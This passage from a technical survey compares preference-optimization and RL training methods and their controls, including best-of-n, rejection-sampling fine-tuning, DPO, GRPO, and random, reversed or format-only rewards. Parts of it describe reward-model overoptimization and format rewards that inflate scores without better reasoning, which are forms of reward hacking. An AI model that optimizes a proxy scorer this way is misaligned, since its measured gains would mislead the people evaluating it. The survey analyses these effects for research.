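| Best-of-n | No | No | Starting checkpoint, at every use |
| RFT | Yes | No | Starting checkpoint, once |
| Iterated RFT | Yes | No | Latest model, once per round |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Usually fixed before training |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Current model, at every step |

Best-of-n sampling measures how much the scorer's preferences can improve results without any training. Suppose best-of-16 raises a starting checkpoint from 50 to 59 on a benchmark, and DPO on the same scorer's labels raises it to 60. Selection by the scorer is then enough to explain almost all of DPO's ten-point gain. DPO is still useful because it reaches about the same score with one sample instead of 16. If best-of-16 stays at 50, the scorer can't pick out the answers that do well on the benchmark, and DPO's gain probably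 has another cause.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model on the answers the scorer selects and discards the rest. If DPO or GRPO beats RFT when starting from the same samples, the gain comes from using the rejected answers, from the different loss, or from fresher samples drawn during training.

### A judge other than the scorer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) includes an early comparison of best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 175-billion-parameter model to answer questions by browsing the web, first by imitating human demonstrations. They then used the same reward model both to pick the best of 64 answers and to train the model with reinforcement learning. Compared with the imitation model's answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58% of the time.

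The reward model would have given the best-of-64 answers the higher score up to 98.5% of the time (64/65). People may disagree with the reward model or with each other, but using it as the judge would have hidden the difference between its scores and human preferences.

A second reward model can serve as the judge, but it may be reliable for best-of-n and unreliable for the trained model. Nakano and colleagues trained one on separate data and found that it predicted human preferences well, except for models trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

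WebGPT gives several possible reasons why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning. Best-of-n had 64 attempts at finding useful websites, it needed no tuning, and the reward model had been trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and its best-of-n version. WebGPT also reports that tuning the imitation model's number of training epochs and sampling temperature closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforcement learning model.

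### Equal KL divergence

Lambert notes that researchers can compare best-of-n with a trained model on KL divergence, even though best-of-n changes no weights. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept its other abilities, so it is natural to compare the two methods at equal KL for fairness, but doing so tends to favour best-of-n.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a synthetic judge. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy with either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

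$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, because the proxy's errors matter more as optimization continues. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times.

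Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same gold score. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting checkpoint, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence can be unrelated to the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how far different methods have optimized.

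Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n beats reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence. Much of the trained model's KL divergence may come from harmless changes in wording, so such a result doesn't show that the model learned little from the preferences. Comparing the methods' gold scores (from the judge) at equal proxy scores (from the reward model being optimized) avoids this problem. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

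### Equal sampling cost

The 2023 DPO paper used best-of-n as a baseline because it separates the quality of the reward model from the success of the reinforcement learning. For the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues drew 128 answers from Preferred-FT, the checkpoint that DPO also started from. A reward model trained on the same preference data picked the best answer, and GPT-4 judged the results. DPO matched or beat Best of 128 when each method used its best sampling temperature. Best-of-n had stopped improving between 64 and 128 samples, so a larger $n$ would probably not have changed the result.

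The result shows that a scorer fitted to the preference labels could produce a gain about as large as DPO's without further training the language model. It does not show that DPO produced its gain in the same way.

Rafailov and colleagues also used Best of 128 as a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance", because the public PPO model they tested did no better than its base model. The proxy is doubtful because best-of-64 had clearly beaten reinforcement learning in *WebGPT*.

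In the units used earlier, sampling 128 answers and scoring them with a model of equal size takes $512NT$ of compute per query, while one answer from the DPO model takes $2NT$. Building 10,000 preference pairs from eight candidates each and training on them takes about $480{,}000NT$, which is less than Best of 128 uses for a thousand queries. Best-of-n therefore takes little compute for an experiment with a few hundred test prompts but a lot for a product that serves many queries.

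Another way to equalize inference compute is to give both models the same number of attempts. Nakano and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling from the reinforcement-learning model was hardly better than best-of-n sampling from the imitation model. They suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which left the scorer less to choose from.

### RFT that keeps drawing new samples

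A fair comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) requires the same prompts, scorer and number of sampled answers. Even so, published comparisons of RFT with GRPO disagree, and much of the disagreement may come from how often RFT draws new samples.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested an iterated form of RFT called RAFT. In each iteration, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and the model trained on the solutions with correct answers. RAFT++ adds two features of GRPO: a correction for samples from a slightly older version of the model, and a limit on how much one answer can change the weights. The paper also tested Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The scores are averages over three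 mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model without training on any wrong answers. The researchers tuned every method, so a poorly tuned baseline doesn't explain the similar gains.

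The zero-average identity for a model's own samples helps explain it. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the model's pass rate on the prompt. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{correct answers only}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{correct and wrong answers}}$$

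because the extra term is $p$ times an average of zero. The left side is RFT on fresh samples, which *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes as reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0. The right side is GRPO before it divides by the standard deviation. Including the wrong answers therefore makes no difference to the average update, although it can make individual updates less noisy. The division then shifts weight between prompts. A prompt with a 10% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, against 0.5 for one with a 50% pass rate, so GRPO gives it about 1.7 times as much relative weight. All of this requires samples from the current model.

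RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Loosening the cap on probability increases kept the answers more varied and improved RAFT++ late in training.

Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beat Reinforce. When all four solutions to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of each one, while GRPO gives each a score of zero. Removing such problems from Reinforce's training gave the largest improvement, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little.

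Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward is a form of filtered, iterated SFT. One of their versions trains the model only on its correct answers, and another also trains it to make its wrong answers less likely.

| Model and test | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
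| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |

Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The second version performs much like GRPO, as the paper claims, but it lowers the probability of failed answers, so it is not RFT in the usual sense. The version that is RFT trailed GRPO by 18 points in the last row.

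Some of their starting scores may also be unreliable. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned for mathematics, scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training and over 80% after it. A score that low probably means that the checker could not read the model's answers. If so, any method that taught the expected format would have appeared to succeed.

Comparisons of RFT with DPO are fewer, and their results conflict. In the mathematics experiment, iterative DPO scored below even plain RAFT, although the DPO runs used different code. For chat, *RS-DPO* (2024) reports a 70.0% win rate on AlpacaEval for DPO trained on pairs of the best-scored sample and a random one, compared with 60.2% for rejection sampling with the same reward model. Each figure has an uncertainty of just under 3 points.

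### A controlled test with a single draw

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) is the most carefully controlled comparison of RFT and GRPO. GRPO automatically concentrates on prompts of intermediate difficulty, because groups of responses with equal rewards produce no update. If this filtering caused GRPO's advantage, RFT trained on the same prompts should get most of the same gain.

Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained LoRA matrices on a synthetic counting task. One problem takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median, which is 652. A program generates the problems and knows every answer. Chaudhry sampled eight answers to each problem from the starting checkpoint to measure its difficulty, then built three training sets:

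- Easy, with 100 problems that the model solved at least six times out of eight.
- Mixed, with 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- Curated, with the 73 Mixed problems that the model solved between one and seven times.

On the Easy and Mixed sets, each method sampled 19,200 answers. RFT drew 192 per problem from the starting checkpoint, all at once, and trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew 64 from the current model at each of its 300 steps. On the Curated set, RFT had only the 14,016 answers to the set's 73 problems, while GRPO still drew 19,200.

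RFT had the advantage in tuning. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and epochs on each of the three training sets and kept the best on a validation set, but used a single recipe from an earlier study for GRPO. The RFT settings scored between 57% and 67% on the validation set, which has 100 problems, so each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The sweep therefore could not reliably identify the best setting, but it probably did not miss a much better one.

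Before training, Chaudhry registered three hypotheses and the results that would refute each. The hypotheses were that mixed difficulty would help both methods, that curated prompts would let RFT recover much of GRPO's advantage, and that GRPO would still lead on the curated prompts. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a harder test set. In the table, greedy accuracy is the accuracy when the model always chooses the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy is the average over eight random samples. The last column gives the share of 100 test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

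| Run | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, Easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| RFT, Mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, Curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Iterated RFT, Curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, Easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, Mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, Curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
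| GRPO with format reward, Mixed | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| GRPO with random reward, Mixed | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

GRPO led RFT in greedy accuracy by 8.4 points on the Easy set, 9.2 on the Mixed set and 10.9 on the Curated set, and all three leads met the threshold for a real difference. The hypothesis about curation failed, because RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the Curated set than on the Mixed set. RFT scored 3.7 points higher on the Mixed set than on the Easy set. GRPO scored 4.4 points higher, but this difference fell short of the threshold because the GRPO runs on the Easy set varied widely between seeds.

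Chaudhry added the Easy and Mixed comparisons between the two methods after seeing the test results, so none of the three leads was both pre-registered and matched on sampled answers. The three leads were similar in size, which suggests that the extra samples don't explain GRPO's lead on the Curated set. Computing time doesn't seem to explain it either, because RFT took longer than GRPO on the Easy set (21.3 GPU-hours to 15.5) and still lost by 8.4 points. On the Mixed set, however, GRPO took longer, at 27.1 GPU-hours to RFT's 7.0, not counting the draw that the RFT runs shared.

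GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the 4,352-token limit, which gave them a score of zero. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would have led by at least 6 points. On the harder test set, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of its answers, too many for a reliable comparison.

### Where the gap comes from

One-round RFT barely changed greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as GRPO's gain over the starting checkpoint. RFT may therefore be a weak control, and Chaudhry points to a possible reason. RFT kept every correct answer, and easy problems produce many more correct answers than hard ones. Hard problems made up a third of the Mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training answers. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard test problems, where the Mixed run rose from 29% to 58%. Limiting the number of answers per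 problem might have helped RFT, but Chaudhry did not test this.

The iterated run tested the effect of fresher samples. It trained on the Curated set in three rounds, each time sampling from the model from the previous round. The resulting model scored 3.2 points higher than one-round RFT, about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This estimate is rough because the iterated run also took more training steps, and because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

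The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences between GRPO and RFT. GRPO also trained on failures, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and drew more answers. By the identity above, the failures should matter little on average if RFT refreshes its samples at every step, and RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO under roughly those conditions. RAFT++ also drew its problems from a pool of about 860,000, while Chaudhry's RFT trained for several epochs on answers to at most 100 problems. Refreshing RFT's samples at every step in Chaudhry's setup would show whether the two studies conflict.

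Chaudhry's results come from one synthetic task and one base model, with three seeds per main run. They show that RFT on a single draw of samples did not match GRPO in this setting, but they do not show that GRPO beats filtered SFT in general.

### Rewards for format and for nothing

Chaudhry also repeated the GRPO run on the Mixed set with two other rewards. One was decided by a coin flip, and the other went to any complete response that gave an explicit final answer, right or wrong. Each control used one seed, so the exact numbers could differ considerably if the runs were repeated.

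Updates alone did not produce GRPO's gain here, since greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7% with random rewards. Random updates can add up over 300 steps, and this recipe had no KL penalty to limit them. It also made only one update per batch, so clipping is unlikely to have turned the noise into a systematic effect.

The format reward lowered greedy accuracy to 63.7% but raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. This 17.8-point rise is about half of the 34.6-point rise from rewarding correct answers, and larger than the rise in any RFT run. With random sampling, the starting checkpoint stated an explicit final answer 77% of the time, and the format reward raised this to 99%. A reader who saw only sampled accuracy could therefore mistake better formatting for better reasoning.

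The format reward did even better on GSM8K, which none of the runs trained on. It raised greedy accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%, while the three GRPO runs with correctness rewards reached 92.7% to 93.3%. Rewarding correct answers clearly helped on the counting task, but its apparent benefit for school mathematics may have come entirely from format.

Scoring can introduce the same confusion. Chaudhry's first answer checker required an exact final line and marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong in a batch of 49,600. Chaudhry replaced it before training began. Otherwise, any run that taught the model to write that line would have raised its measured accuracy without helping it solve more problems.

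### Sixty-four attempts at each problem

The starting checkpoint solved 98% of the tested problems at least once in 64 attempts. Best-of-64 with a perfect checker would therefore score 98%, and none of the trained models exceeded that. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Some of those occasional successes may have been lucky guesses, since the answers are single integers and the checker ignores the reasoning.

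The starting checkpoint solved 80.3% of the 100 problems when given eight attempts at each. The GRPO model trained on the Mixed set solved 77.1% of the full 300-problem test with a single sample. One sample from the trained model was therefore roughly as accurate as using a perfect checker to pick from eight of the starting checkpoint's answers. No such checker exists for a new question, so best-of-n would need a learned scorer and would probably do worse.

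When both models had eight attempts, the GRPO model still led by 91.5% to 80.3%, but the lead had disappeared at 64 attempts. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which best-of-n quality falls at large $n$ after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and proposes training directly for the best score among several samples.

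## Experiments with random and reversed preference labels

The controls in this section change the preference labels and keep the training the same, whereas matched SFT, best-of-n and RFT keep the labels but use them differently. Researchers call several of these label controls "random", although they remove different information.

### What each design removes

| Design | What it destroys | What it leaves intact |
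|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels: a coin decides the label on each existing pair | The direction of the labels | The prompts, the answers and the choice of which answers to compare |
| Reversed labels: every label changes sides | Only the correct direction, since the labels carry as much information as before | The prompts, the answers and the pairing |
| Partial flips: fewer than half of the labels change sides | Some of the labels' reliability | The correct direction on average |
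| New random pairs: draw two answers, then toss a coin | The direction and the choice of answers to compare | The prompts and the pool of answers |
| Shuffled prompts: each pair gets another pair's prompt | The fit between the prompt and the pair | The answers and which one counts as chosen |

"Random" can also describe how researchers choose which answers to label. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a language model still judges the randomly selected pairs, so the labels may be essential even if random selection does well.

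*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) combines several of these designs on one set of 5,000 pairs. Its DPO runs use the original labels, labels swapped with a probability of 50%, and fully reversed labels. The runs with original and randomly swapped labels differ only in the direction of the labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of that direction. Other runs use SFT on the chosen answers, on the rejected answers, and on the chosen answers with a KL penalty, which tests the effect of the pull towards the reference model.

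### Three controls in one clinical study

The hospital-summary experiment by Liu and colleagues compared SFT, best-of-n and random pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight candidate summaries for each of 2,160 prompts about 72 patients. The claim-checking critic found a pair with a clear enough contrast for 1,513 of them. By the critic's count, the chosen summaries averaged 0.48 unsupported claims and the rejected ones 4.77. A claim is "unsupported" here if the records contradict it, and the critic separately counts claims that the records don't address.

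The test used 120 prompts about 20 other patients. The critic judged the summaries, as did GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. The last four rows show the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Run | Unsupported claims, by the critic | Unsupported claims, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| SFT on the chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 3.4% | 8.3% |
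| DPO, main run | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| DPO, full method | 1.34% ± 0.30 | 7.39% ± 0.45 |
| DPO, random pairs | 10.33% ± 0.79 | 10.16% ± 1.12 |
| DPO, no error limits on the pairs | 1.97% ± 0.50 | 7.05% ± 0.28 |
| DPO, no controls on coverage or repetition | 1.56% ± 0.23 | 8.56% ± 0.67 |

SFT barely helped, but this is weak evidence against imitation as the cause of DPO's gain, because the SFT run seems to have learned little from its examples. The chosen summaries had only about a fifth as many unsupported claims as randomly drawn candidates, so a model that imitated them perfectly should have scored around 2% or 3% by the critic's count, far below the 10.1% that SFT reached. Liu and colleagues trained the summarizer with LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is low for SFT. If the SFT run used that rate, poor tuning could explain much of its failure.

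Best-of-8 used the critic to select summaries without training the summarizer. It achieved 83% of the main DPO run's improvement by the critic's count and 63% by GPT-4o's. The selection rule added one point for each supported claim and subtracted 1.1 for each unsupported one. The rule could favour a long summary with several errors over a shorter one with none, so a stricter rule might have come closer to DPO.

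### How much of the gain random pairs reproduce

Dividing the random run's improvement by the full method's gives the share of the gain that random pairs reproduce:

$$\text{critic: } \frac{10.7 - 10.33}{10.7 - 1.34} \approx 4\%, \qquad \text{GPT-4o: } \frac{11.6 - 10.16}{11.6 - 7.39} \approx 34\%$$

Random pairs reproduce almost none of the gain by the critic's count, but about a third by GPT-4o's. Both figures are rough, since moving the random run's score up or down by one standard deviation gives a range of −4% to 12% for the critic and 8% to 61% for GPT-4o. The shares also depend on the starting checkpoint's score, which has no estimate of variation across seeds. SFT and random pairs improved the GPT-4o score by similar amounts, 1.6 and 1.4 points, so a starting score that was high by chance could explain some of both gains.

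The full method's advantage over random pairs is more certain. Averaged by patient, it is 8.65 points by the critic's count (95% confidence interval 6.76 to 10.49) and 3.29 points by GPT-4o's (1.92 to 4.78).

The judges' results differ partly because DPO trained the model on the critic's verdicts, including its mistakes. To pick rejected summaries, Liu and colleagues used claims that the critic flagged with high confidence, but only about 29% of those flags were correct on the development data. A model can lower the critic's count by avoiding sentences that the critic wrongly flags, without becoming more accurate. The share measured with GPT-4o is therefore the better guide to how much of the real improvement came without the critic's preferences, although its range is wide.

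The two runs shared only 6.41% of their pairs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of label direction. The two summaries in a random pair were also nearly equal in quality, averaging 2.20 and 2.28 unsupported claims. The random run did not use the filters against repetition and large differences in the number of claims. It kept the critic's choice of prompts, since every run used the 1,513 prompts that had produced a clear contrast.

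The last row of the table suggests how much the filters matter. That run kept the critic's preference direction but dropped the filters on coverage, repetition and number of claims, which raised GPT-4o's count from 7.39% to 8.56%. This 1.17-point increase is about 40% of the gap between the full method and random pairs. Without the filters, the critic's counts for chosen and rejected summaries differed more, so a stronger contrast by the critic's standard did not produce better summaries.

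Liu and colleagues' other tests compare the main DPO run only with the starting checkpoint. Two researchers who did not know which model wrote which summary preferred the DPO model's for factual faithfulness in 56 of 100 assessments and the starting checkpoint's in 18. On 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, DPO lowered GPT-4o's count from 11.17% to 10.22%. These results show that the training stage helped, but not that the preferences caused the improvement. The 0.95-point improvement on the newer dataset is smaller than the 1.44-point improvement from training on random pairs in the original test.

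Random pairs can also reproduce more of a gain. In Gwak and Ritter's experiment, they account for 60% of the gain, but every answer was already correct there and the real labels had less to add.

### Reversing every label

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* used reversal to test whether a judge's labels could make a model prefer a particular animal. A model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A copy of the model, instructed to love an animal such as cats, acted as the judge. The researchers computed how much this instruction raised the judge's log-probability for each sequence, then paired the sequences with the largest and smallest increases. They ran DPO with the sequence with the larger increase as chosen, and again with the labels reversed. The control run used pairs from a judge without the instruction.

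| Animal | Original labels, change from control | Reversed labels, change from control | Label effect | Label-free effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 6.67 | −1.20 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 6.62 | 2.89 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 0.68 | −0.39 |

The scores measure how strongly the model favours the animal in multiple-choice questions. The last two columns apply the reversed-label split but use the control run in place of the starting checkpoint. Most of the change follows the labels for cats and lions, but the effect for pandas is too small to say much about.

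Reversing the labels was more informative when the judge chose between two sequences by writing its answer. After DPO on the judge's original labels, the model favoured cats more than the control did on 82% of the questions. After DPO on the reversed labels, the model favoured cats more than the control did on every question. The effect therefore did not follow the direction of the labels, although the first run alone would have suggested that DPO had transmitted the judge's preference.

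A reversed run can also fail so badly that we learn little from it about the original gain. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) swapped the labels on half of the pairs and then on all of them. With all labels swapped, DPO scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. A model that solves none of the GSM8K problems has probably stopped writing usable answers, so comparing it with the original model is a misleading way to judge what caused the gain.

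*Triple Preference Optimization* adds an SFT term on a separate "gold" answer, which helped the model keep acceptable performance when preference labels were swapped. A random-label control for this method needs the same SFT term, and an SFT run on the gold answers alone would show how much the term contributes.

### Shuffling the prompts

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) randomized the prompts of some pairs instead of their labels. They started from near misses, such as an answer with three bullet points to a prompt that asked for two. An ordinary pair ranks a corrected answer above the near miss. Their method adds a second pair with the same two answers and a new prompt that the near miss satisfies, so the near miss becomes the chosen answer. They built 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reverse pairs. In the control, they shuffled the prompts among the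 reverse pairs, so the preferences no longer matched the prompts.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | Ordinary pairs only | Plus reverse pairs with shuffled prompts | Plus reverse pairs with matching prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| IFEval average | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| IFBench average | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 35.5 |

All three benchmarks test instruction following, and Multi-IF does so over several turns in eight languages. Reverse pairs with shuffled prompts produced half of the improvement over ordinary pairs on Multi-IF's third turn, about a third on IFEval, and none on IFBench. One likely reason for the partial gains is that ordinary pairs teach the model to avoid near misses in general, and any pair that prefers a near miss partly counteracts this. The shuffled pairs would then act as regularization.

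Wang and colleagues also duplicated 282 ordinary pairs to test whether having more pairs mattered on its own. They measured how often the model ranked the near miss above the corrected answer under the new prompt on held-out examples. The duplicates left this rate at 6.8%, while the matching reverse pairs raised it to 62.3%.

### Flip-rate curves

Studies of noisy labels usually flip a growing fraction of the labels and plot the result. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. They flipped labels at random in one set of runs. In another, they chose which labels to flip by answer length, which made shorter answers look better. They measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which training raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected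 one.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped UltraFeedback labels at random and used a reward model to compare the quality of each trained model's answers with those of a model trained for two epochs of DPO on clean labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) measured win rates against a larger model, PaLM 2-L, on a planning task.

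| DPO result | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, reward accuracy, random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Cho and colleagues, reward accuracy, flips by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, win rate, two epochs | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Luo and colleagues, win rate, one epoch | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 | – |
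| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, win rate | – | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | – |

Flipping preference labels by length does much more damage than flipping them at random, because random errors partly cancel while length-dependent errors all push the model toward the same wrong rule. With 10% of labels flipped by length, reward accuracy is already close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method that tolerates random flips may therefore still fail with real labellers, whose mistakes can have a common cause.

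Luo and colleagues' results also show that differences in training time can hide differences in label quality. Training for two epochs with 20% of labels flipped gave a win rate of 41.7%, while one epoch on clean labels gave 37.8%. A comparison could therefore favour a noisy dataset over a clean one if the model trained longer on the noisy data.

The noisy labels still contained much of the useful information, but plain DPO did not make use of it, so the fall in its scores does not measure how much information the flips destroyed. Luo and colleagues' own method gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's predictions. With 30% of labels flipped, it beat clean-label DPO in 55.1% of comparisons, while plain DPO won only 34.5%.

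The curve also doesn't show how much of DPO's gain came from the labels unless it includes the starting checkpoint and a 50% flip rate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* reports a score of 47.7% for the SFT model. Its three DPO scores lie almost on a straight line, which would reach about 76% at a flip rate of 50%. If the line held that far, labels with no information would still produce most of the gain. But the derivation for random labels predicts no systematic gain at that point, so the curve should bend sharply downward after 30%. Testing this would require a run with fully shuffled labels.

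Flipped labels do more harm in other settings, and the harm depends on the data and the loss as well as the flip rate. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, the DPO variant used in *Pre-DPO*, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The score rose from 17.1 to 32.1 with clean labels but only to 25.1 with 20% of them flipped, about half the gain. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO's win rate against the answers used for SFT fell by about 6 points on two of them and by 21.6 points on the third, from 56.8% to 35.2%. On the third dataset, the win rate with IPO, a related loss, fell only from 54.2% to 51.6%.

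All of these curves stop at 30% or 40% because they are meant to measure how much noise a method can tolerate. Few studies fully randomize the labels on unchanged pairs. Of those described so far, only *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and *Triple Preference Optimization* do, while Liu and colleagues and Gwak and Ritter drew new random pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reaches 50% noise, but in an additional set of labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. It leaves the ordinary labels intact, so the experiment tests only what the additional ones contribute.

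### Why reward accuracy is not output quality

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, DPO reaches a reward accuracy of 63.3% with clean labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy falls to 57.0% with 40% random flips and to 52.0% with length-dependent flips. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), whose procedure Cho and colleagues followed, reports a similar fall for random flips, from 63.6% to 55.2%. These figures measure how well the model ranks answers supplied to it, not what it writes.

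Reward accuracy doesn't measure the size of each change. Flipping 40% of the labels doesn't change the sign of the optimal reward gap between two answers, so accuracy could in theory be as high as with clean labels, although the model would have moved much less from its starting checkpoint. Accuracy also counts a pair as correct when both answers become less likely but the rejected one's probability falls further, even if the model then writes something worse than either.

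In practice, models that rank preference pairs more accurately also do not always produce better responses. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF*, adding noise to the extra labels slightly raised one variant's accuracy on test pairs while its win rate fell. With no flipped labels, Luo and colleagues' method beat ordinary DPO in 52.8% of comparisons, but its accuracy on clean preferences was slightly lower than DPO's. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with DPO on ordinary pairs ranked 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly under their original prompts, but it scored 3.3 points below its starting checkpoint on the third turn of Multi-IF.

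## Experiments with random rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no preference pairs, but as with preference optimization, researchers need a control to separate the gain due to the training signal from the gain due to the rest of the run. A random control is also easy to build for RLVR, by replacing the answer checker with a coin flip. Researchers have run this control more often than the one that assigns preference labels by coin flip, and on some models random rewards have produced gains nearly as large as those from real rewards.

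The cause of a gain from random rewards determines whether it should worry someone who uses DPO. If the gain comes from clipping, it would not recur in a DPO run with random labels, because DPO doesn't clip its updates. But if the starting checkpoint already has abilities that almost any training on mathematics prompts brings out, a random-label run could show the gain too.

### Five rewards for one model

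Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, with GRPO for 300 steps. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 under one of five rules.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 | Share of the correct-reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the answer key | 29.1 | 100% |
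| Majority vote | It matches the starting checkpoint's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect | It matches that most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | A fair coin lands heads | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | It puts something in a box for the final answer | 13.8 | 47% |

The coin-flip reward reproduced about three quarters of the gain. The incorrect reward did even better. It uses only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong, so it also changes the training prompts and is not simply a reversed reward. Shao and colleagues add that many of these wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward may still reinforce mostly sound reasoning. The incorrect reward also requires an answer the checker can parse, which makes it partly a format reward.

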